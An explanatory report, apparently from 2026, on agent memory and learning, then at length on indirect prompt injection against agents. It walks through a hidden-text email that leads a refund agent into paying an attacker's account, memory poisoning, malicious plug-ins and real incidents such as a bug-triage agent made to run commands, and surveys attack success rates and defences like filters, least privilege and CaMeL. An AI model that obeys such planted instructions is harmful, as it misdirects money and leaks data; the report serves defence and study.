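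These tasks were designed to reward learning. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta, 2026) instead gave agents ordinary benchmark tasks one after another, with up to 20 phone-assistant tasks or 40 software repairs in a single session. The agents kept their conversation and files throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often as when they started each task afresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points. With experience, the agents produced 20% to 60% less text, which reduced one part of the cost of running them, but they also became less consistent. On the software repairs, GPT-5.4's average success rate barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

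One agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It kept the script in its files and reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Runs that used scripts with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the fixed limits may not explain the whole gap.

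Other studies show that selected lessons can help. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave an agent lessons from its failures, its successes, both or neither, in sequences of 200 tasks for each of four users. Lessons from failures helped it cover more parts of a request, for example by finding a separate tool for each subtask. With lessons from successes alone, it finished in the fewest turns. The two kinds together brought both benefits. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a repair rule improved results when the agent retrieved it only for the type of task it came from, but caused losses when retrieved for every type.

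### Why notes get worse

Many memory systems have the model rewrite its notes after every task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. It still solved all of them when it wrote its notes in one pass over all the solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

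The researchers also let a coding agent manage its own notes however it liked over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first. Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of the benefit, but the other three ended up performing no better than they did without memory, or worse.

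Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model may lump unlike cases together, drop the conditions attached to a lesson, or draw too narrow a lesson from near-identical cases. In the shop, "refund without a photo if the item cost under $20" could become "refund without a photo" after a few rewrites, which would cost the shop money.

Raw records of past runs worked about as well as most of the rewritten notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, likewise finds that simply using recent history often works better than purpose-built memory. The shop would do better to keep its original records, have the agent rewrite its notes only rarely, and keep separate notes for different kinds of refund. But the records grow without limit, so an agent in use for a long time will eventually need good summaries.

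### Learning in the weights

The alternative is continual learning through the weights, where experience changes the model itself. The simplest version is fine-tuning, or further training on records of the agent's own work. The shop could collect a month of corrected refunds and train the model to produce the corrected versions. In principle, this could teach the model skills and judgment that nobody has put into words, as its original training did.

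The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys performance on an old one. Suppose a model had a single weight *w*, with an error of (*w* − 1)² on refunds and (*w* + 1)² on delivery complaints. Training on refunds sets *w* to 1. Training next only on delivery complaints moves *w* to −1 and raises the refund error from 0 to 4. One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old cases into the new training. With equal parts refunds and delivery complaints, *w* settles at 0 and both errors are 1. Another remedy is penalising changes to weights that mattered for the old task. A real model has billions of weights, so training can usually find a much better compromise, but rehearsal requires the old data, and a penalty strong enough to protect old skills also slows new learning.

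Two newer ideas build learning into how the model runs. In test-time training, the model updates some of its weights while it works on the current input, for instance by training itself to predict the text it has just read. In nested learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, parts of the model change at different speeds, so the fast parts can absorb the current task while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. Asawa and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly judged test-time training by how well the model predicts text, absorbs inserted facts or handles a new task after seeing training examples. These tests don't measure whether an agent gets better at a job over weeks.

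Froger and colleagues got clearer results with a more modest method. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 30 billion parameters in long sessions. Each example began with about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, followed by six new tasks, and the reward for each task also depended on how later tasks turned out. The training used only phone-assistant tasks. On software repair, which was not in the training, the model scored 6.0 percentage points lower when it worked in one long session than when it started each task afresh. The drop was 21.9 points for a model trained on the same kind of data one task at a time. This suggests that developers can train models to use their experience better, although it is not continual learning, because the weights stop changing before deployment.

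Suppose a provider did let the weights change for each customer. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, so separate copies for 10,000 customers would take up 10,000 terabytes. Storage is the easiest problem to solve. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the provider leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on for each customer. If each add-on is a thousandth of the model's size, the 10,000 add-ons take up 10 terabytes in total.

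The other obstacles are harder:

- **Privacy.** A model trained on customers' emails may memorise parts of them and repeat them to someone else. The shop can delete a customer's notes from a database, but to remove her from the weights it may have to retrain from a version that never saw her data.
- **Rollback.** If the agent learns something harmful on Tuesday and nobody notices until Friday, restoring Monday's weights also erases everything useful it learned since. A line in a notes file is much easier to find and remove.
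- **Safety testing.** Developers now test a model before release and then serve the same weights to everyone. Daily updates for 10,000 customers would create 3.65 million versions a year, and an update that improves refunds could weaken the model's resistance to fraud.

### Is continual learning necessary?

In his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that large companies were slow to use AI because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of language models, not because their managers were too conservative. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for tasks such as cleaning up transcripts and picking clips, and rated the models' work five out of ten. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed their own mistakes and learned what his audience liked. The models did not retain his feedback. Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar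 employment would disappear.

Patel (2025) added to his argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if AI that learns like a human were close, because such an AI could pick up these skills on the job.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview. He said that developers train models on programs such as Excel to give them enough variety to generalise to tasks they have never practised, rather than to cover every program one by one. Language models had generalised in this way when their training moved from narrow collections of text to the whole internet. He said such a model already knows far more than any new employee and can learn the rest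 from its prompt, where a million tokens amounts, by his estimate, to days or weeks of human reading. He thought that generalising from training and learning from the prompt might be enough for most of AI's economic value, including trillions of dollars in revenue.

Amodei's best evidence was programming. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code, and that a lack of experience at the company was not one of the main complaints about Claude Code. Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, but Karpathy's switch to coding agents two months earlier, without any advance in continual learning, also supports it. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it means a model can get from text what takes a person six months to learn.

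Both are partly right, and their disagreement is over how much of a job is written down. Most of what a refund agent needs already is, but a video editor's sense of what will hold an audience is much harder to find in any file.

Longer prompts are a less certain solution than Amodei suggests. An employee who reads and writes 40,000 tokens a day would get through five million in six months. At the quarter of a megabyte per token assumed earlier for stored keys and values, one agent would need about 1.2 terabytes of memory to hold that many. Amodei considers this an engineering problem, and thinks models may get worse with long prompts because developers trained them on shorter ones. But when Froger and colleagues raised the prompt limit from 200,000 tokens to a million in the software repairs, every model did worse than when it started each task afresh. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 percentage points and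 Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.1.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to Patel's essay that learning on the job is very useful, but guessed that something else limits AI on most useful tasks. He wrote that coding agents in mid-2025 failed mainly because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. He thought reinforcement learning could come to resemble how people learn at work, but that models still learned too little from each piece of feedback and were too easily fooled about whether they had done well. He thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's own tasks, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

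Patel's own ratings suggest that models can improve at his tasks without learning on the job. In February 2026 he said they might do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips, up from the five out of ten he gave them for similar work eight months earlier. He still hired people, because the models didn't improve with his feedback.

The two sides disagree less about whether continual learning will arrive than about whether it is needed. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. One *AI 2027* author replied with even odds by the end of 2028, and expected a crude version first, in which developers fine-tune models on real work every week and then every day. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, though he thinks most of AI's value doesn't depend on it.

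## How can outsiders take control of an agent?

An email written to manipulate the shop's refund agent could work even if the agent had a better memory and made fewer mistakes. The agent has to read whatever strangers send, and anything it reads can change what it does.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the version that matters most for agents, which they called indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves instructions where an application will later fetch them, such as on a web page or in an inbox, and the application passes them to the model, so the attacker never has to interact with the model directly. They showed that this worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built as tests.

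### One stream of text

The refund agent's prompt reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, from which the model computes

P(next token | shop's instructions, tool descriptions, customer's email)

The model processes the email in the same way as the shop's instructions. The harness marks where each part of the input came from, and developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model likely to put the owner's instructions first. No software enforces this. An attacker succeeds if he finds wording that will probably lead the model to make a wrongful payment.

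The agent's job is to act on requests in emails, so the shop can't solve this by telling it to ignore them all. A request to refund the customer's card looks much like a request to refund some other account. The difference is whether the sender has the authority to ask, which the model has to infer from the text.

Programmers largely solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites use a language called SQL to query their databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it as a command. Websites can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as a value, whatever it contains.

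A prompt has no separate blanks for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar cure. Filters, special training and labels that mark text as data all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a model that only predicts the next token. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He thinks organisations can make attacks rarer and less harmful, but should not use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

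### From an email to a wrongful payment

Suppose the refund agent may issue payments of up to $200 without approval. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker buys something for $180 with a stolen card and writes to complain that it arrived broken. Below the complaint, in text that a human reader wouldn't see, he adds a passage that looks like a notice from the shop's payments team. According to the notice, refunds for this order must go to a different account.
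2. The harness adds the whole email to the prompt, including the hidden passage.
3. The agent looks up the order. The order is real, the delivery was recent and the amount is under the limit, so nothing in the database contradicts the email.
4. The model treats the false notice as shop policy and requests a payment of $180 to the attacker's account.
5. The payment tool checks the amount, which is allowed, and sends the money.
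6. The agent writes a polite reply and closes the case, which looks like any other refund in the day's summary.

No one broke into a computer or stole a password. Each component did what the shop had set it up to do, apart from the model in step 4. If one such email in a hundred works, each earns the attacker $1.80 on average, and emails cost almost nothing to send. (He does need an order for each, which would slow him down.)

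Step 6 makes the attack hard to notice. Many users see only an agent's final message, and few would read a log of its tool calls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore generally counts an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final message gave no sign of it.

### Three conditions for data theft

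Attackers may want information instead of money. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The refund agent has all three capabilities, since it can look up customers' addresses, read strangers' emails and send replies. An attacker could try to make it include another customer's address in its reply to him. If the shop removed any one of these capabilities, this theft would be impossible, even if the model were easy to trick. For example, if the agent could read emails and look up orders but not send anything out, it couldn't send the address to the attacker.

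The last condition is easy to overlook because an agent can send data out without a messaging tool. In a 2025 demonstration that Willison describes, the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The researchers hid instructions in tiny type on a web page disguised as a technical guide. The agent read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by having a browsing sub-agent visit a malicious site.

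The three conditions apply only to data theft. The wrongful refund required only a stranger's text and an agent that could make payments, so a shop can still lose money even if its agent has no access to private data and cannot send messages to outsiders.

### Other ways in

A malicious email normally affects only the run in which the agent reads it, but the effect can last if the agent has persistent memory. Suppose an email in March leads the refund agent to save a note that a customer is approved for refunds to a second account. The agent pays nothing that day, so there is nothing to detect. In May the customer sends an innocent-looking complaint, and the agent retrieves its note and follows it. By then the original email is no longer in the prompt, and the note looks like something the agent learned from its supervisor. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that separate research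 teams demonstrated four attacks within ten days in July 2026, including one that poisoned memory and another on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

Attackers can also take control of an agent through its tools. A company can extend an agent with plug-ins, which connect it to other services, or with skills, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. The model reads a plug-in's description and a skill's instructions as part of its prompt, so whoever writes them can steer the agent without sending it anything. A plug-in's author can also put the harmful behaviour in its code, and then the attack doesn't depend on tricking the model. For example, a courier plug-in for the refund agent could track parcels correctly while sending every customer's address to its author.

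The AI Now Institute, a research group, found that text in outside code can hijack the agents that users rely on to judge whether the code is safe.

Agents also read messages from one another. Suppose the shop uses one agent to summarise emails and another to issue payments. The second agent may never see an attacker's email, but the email can hijack the first agent's summary. The second agent may be less likely to reject the attacker's instructions when they come from another of the shop's agents. Agents from different companies also need to verify each other's identity. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* ("Your AI agent may send money to the wrong place"), reports that agents have learned to negotiate with each other but fail to ask for credentials, so a payment can go to the wrong party.

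### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *k* attempts works with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. This risk compounds as errors do, and the shop's agent has to resist every attempt because a single success is enough for the attacker.

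Repeated attacks succeed less often than the single-attempt rate suggests, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, 4.7% of single prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attackers given 100 tries succeeded 63% of the time, compared with the 99% expected if attempts were independent.

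Whether the attacker adapts also matters. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) distinguishes fixed attacks, which reuse prepared text, from searches in which a language model keeps revising the text, and from attackers that developers train by reinforcement learning. Fixed attacks are easy to run and compare, but a developer can train a model to resist them without making it resistant to new ones. Two published trained attackers never succeeded against the best models, so they received no reward to learn from.

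#### Fixed attacks

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes results for 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition. The testers chose attacks that worked on several models. The attacks cover 28 scenarios and are meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
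| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Meta's Muse Spark did best among the other companies' models, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the others ran in their publicly available form, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude. But OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6, so the figures are weak evidence about its current models.

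#### People who adapt

The attacks in that test came from a series of competitions. Dziemian and colleagues describe an earlier round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. They succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

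Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate against every model, with no sign that the competitors were running out of ideas. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the toughest model, also worked best on the other models, where between 44% and 81% of them succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Unlike most criminals, competitors could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. The models they tested are also a year old, and attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

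#### Machines that adapt

Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker, Shade, which combines search with reinforcement learning and human ideas. Anthropic had it make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, that number would have been about 27. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, across 23 scenarios. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, the success rate against Opus 5 fell to 0.18%, with successes in four scenarios.

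Shade had been adapted to these scenarios using older models before Anthropic ran it against the new ones. Because it had not been adapted to Opus 5 itself, the results probably make Opus 5 look somewhat safer than it is.

Progress looks even faster for agents that click and type on a screen like a person. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200, as VentureBeat reported. In July, Shade's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in only one of 14 such scenarios. For browser agents, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result, but the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be up to about 2%. The successor, Opus 5.5, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's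 *System Card* (2026) for that model, though Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

The strongest evidence against a solution came from Google DeepMind in November. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single attacking model with 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test up to 20 attacks, for a maximum of 320. The agents shared notes on a whiteboard, could look up the best attacks found so far, and started with a library of strategies that had worked on an older model.

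The researchers built 100 scenarios. In each, an agent was in the middle of one job, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker had to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that records a blood pressure reading, with exactly the right details. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
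| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly safe against weaker attacking models, but not against one as capable as itself. The stronger attacker settled on promising ideas faster and was better at making the unwanted call look like a necessary step in the user's task. Testing an agent against an older, weaker model can therefore make it seem safer than it is.

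Defenders improve too. When each Gemini model attacked itself, it succeeded within 150 attempts in 83% of scenarios for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for 4 Argon. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Argon isn't a Flash model, but there is no sign here that attackers are gaining an advantage.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally places around its models. They also chose harmless goals for the attacks, to test whether a model follows an attacker's instructions at all. This may have made the attacks easier, because a model might record a stray blood pressure reading but refuse to send money to a stranger. The researchers point out that a series of harmless steps can add up to harm.

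#### Differences between tasks

Attacks have succeeded more often in tests run outside the big developers. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, tested models from several families. On average, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as successes for the attacker, while a stricter automatic check counted 15.4%. The agents openly refused in at most 1% of runs. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models had to use to produce compliance paperwork. These attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, and more than 80% of the time against three small open models. By comparison, Shade succeeded in 0.31% of its attempts against Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's coding test.

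Sonnet 5 resisted nearly all the document attacks that told it to ignore its instructions or leak data, so the successful attacks behind its average must mostly be of other, less blatant kinds. A shop should therefore be wary of applying a rate measured on coding to an agent that reads customers' emails. Results from finished products would be more useful. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's latest competition, a three-week contest with large prizes, targets agents in the harnesses that companies sell.

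Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and that repeated failures raise the chance of detection. A hundred strange emails from one customer would probably attract attention. But if the attacker can guess which model the shop uses, he can build an imitation of its refund agent, practise on it unseen, and send the shop only an email that worked on the imitation. He can also put one attack on a public web page and wait for thousands of agents to read it.

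### Demonstrations and real attacks

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, as quoted by Willison, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Researchers have since found many examples. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test to help Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The researchers sent a customer two cents, with instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the AI assistant in the bank's app about recent transactions, it read the description and presented a convincing, personalised phishing message inside the app. No customer lost money. The attack on Antigravity was also a demonstration.

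Criminals have begun to try the same thing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents pay in cryptocurrency. The finding doesn't show that any agent paid. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported.

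Other attacks did reach users. In September 2025, a plug-in called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, began copying every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked as advertised. The plug-in itself copied the messages, so the attack did not depend on manipulating the model.

In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of the popular coding agent Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines without asking. Cline's developers had used an AI agent to sort bug reports, and a security researcher had shown that text in a report's title could make the agent run commands and expose the credentials for publishing new versions. Users downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it. OpenClaw was not malicious, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have used the same access to install malicious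 software.

The number of known cases is a poor measure of the danger. A well-concealed attack looks like an ordinary refund, so some victims won't notice it, and companies that do have little reason to publicise it. Few agents can yet move money on their own, which also limits how much can be stolen. David C notes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, once many websites used databases, and he fears that prompt injection will follow the same path. If organisations don't let agents make payments or see private data because they fear hijacking, thefts are low partly because of that caution, and could rise quickly if organisations relaxed it.

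## Which defences against hijacking work, and what do they cost?

The shop can protect its refund agent by making the model less likely to follow instructions in a malicious email, or by limiting the harm when the model follows them anyway. The average loss from such an email is the chance that the attack works multiplied by the loss if it does, so halving either one halves the average loss. But the shop knows the most it can lose on one payment, $200, because its payment software enforces that limit. It can only estimate the chance that an attack works, and that estimate goes out of date when someone invents a better attack.

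### Prompts, training and filters

The easiest defences to implement are changes to the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text.

Other defences change the model. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank tool outputs. Filters instead use a second, often much smaller, model to remove injected instructions before the agent reads them.

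Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 defences of these kinds, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their attacks repeat a loop in which the attacker writes several texts, scores them and uses the best to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways: calculations on the model's internals, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model modifies the best texts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best.

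Ten of the defences were against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Change the prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
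| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other two defences, meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content, failed at least 96% of the time. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences more than half the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

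Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their search had access to a filter's confidence in each verdict. Their results therefore show that a determined expert can break these defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

They also draw a lesson from image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks failed and only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model worked. OpenAI does something similar with its browser agent, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. An automated attacker searches for new methods, and OpenAI retrains the agent to resist them. This kind of training is probably one reason attacks on the best models now succeed much less often than they did a year ago.

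### Filters against a cheap attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do jobs in a simulated bank, messaging service and travel agency while attackers plant text in what the agents read. The attacker in *AutoDojo* doesn't know which defence it faces, sees only how often each planted text works, and has six rounds to rewrite its text.

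| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks done | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that work | Claude Haiku 4.5: tasks done | Claude Haiku 4.5: attacks that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 70.2% | 1.8% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 1.8% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 33.4% | 68.4% | 1.5% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.8% |

PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks. It also prevented the agents from finishing many ordinary tasks, because it deletes sentences that look like instructions, including some the agents need. It would be a poor choice for the refund agent, whose customers send it requests.

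The choice of model mattered more than the choice of filter. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence was far safer than GPT-4o-mini with any of these three. Both are small, old models, but PIGuard also did badly with the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, where it cut completed tasks from 89.5% to 54.4% and 8.2% of attacks still worked.

Filters struggle with attacks that contain no instructions. In one case, a user asks an agent to pay a bill from a file that an attacker has tampered with. PIGuard removes a passage that gives the agent orders. But when the attacker writes a false account number as an ordinary line of the invoice, there are no orders for PIGuard to remove, and the agent pays into that account. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this sort of social engineering.

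Vague requests make attacks easier. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks worked 17% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, but 54% when the user had let the agent's choice of action depend on what it read. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but it supports OpenAI's advice, reported by The Decoder, to give agents explicit instructions instead of telling them to go through an inbox and do whatever is needed.

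Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the best results for a current product. In auto mode, one check scans incoming text for injections and a classifier reviews the agent's actions before they happen. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts worked with OpenAI's equivalent review mode and 19.03% without it.

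That test was only partly adaptive, since Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. It also can't show how much protection auto mode adds for Claude, because only 0.09% of attempts worked without auto mode on the same models. The improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer evidence that a second check can help.

Checks in ordinary code can withstand attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But secrets are unusually easy to check for. The shop can't list every harmful email in advance, though it can write rules about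 payments.

### Giving the agent less power

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its job requires. The refund agent's payment tool can be restricted to accept only an order number and always refund the card used for the purchase. An email then can't redirect the money, even if it hijacks the agent. The drawback is that staff have to handle refunds for customers whose cards have expired.

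Short-lived credentials apply the same principle to time. The payment system could give the agent an access token that works for one order and expires after ten minutes, so a thief who copied it would gain little. A hijacked agent can still misuse its own valid token during the run. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

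Progent tries to automate least privilege by having a language model turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, which ordinary code then enforces. Progent's creators reported that their own adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Ma and colleagues got a similar range, 0.5% to 7.7%, across five models, while the share of tasks the agents finished fell by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points. But on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share that GPT-4o-mini finished from 46.7% to 6.7%. Permitted actions are hard to list in advance when the agent has to find out what the task is.

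Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule for designers. In any one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

This is close to Willison's three conditions for data theft, but C also covers actions such as payments. The refund agent has all three properties. Without A, it could read only emails from people the shop trusts, which rules out most customers. Without B, it couldn't look up orders. So the shop would have to give up C by having the agent draft refunds for a person to approve.

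Other agents give up less by following the rule. Meta suggests that a research agent could browse the web in a sandbox with no saved logins, and that an internal coding agent could change production systems if it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it could search the web, then lose its outside connections before it opens private files.

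Meta's examples are hypothetical, and its post reports no tests. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that some of the most wanted uses, such as agents running in the background, don't fit the rule.

### CaMeL: separate the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an attempt to let an agent keep all three properties. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A refund would work like this:

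1. **Plan.** A trusted model receives the shop's instructions but never sees the email. It writes a short program:

```
email = read_email()
order_number, broken = isolated_model(email)
order = look_up(order_number)
if broken and order.days <= 30 and order.price <= 200:
    pay(order.card, order.price)
```

2. **Read.** An isolated model with no tools reads the email and returns the values the program asks for.
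3. **Track.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its origin. The order number came from the email, and the card came from the shop's database.
4. **Check.** Before the payment, the interpreter applies the shop's rules, such as a requirement that the destination come from the shop's own records.

The attacker's false notice about a different account reaches only the isolated model. Even if the notice misleads that model, it doesn't change where the money goes, because the program never requests an account from the model. If the program had requested the account from the customer, the answer would be labelled "email" and the interpreter would block the payment.

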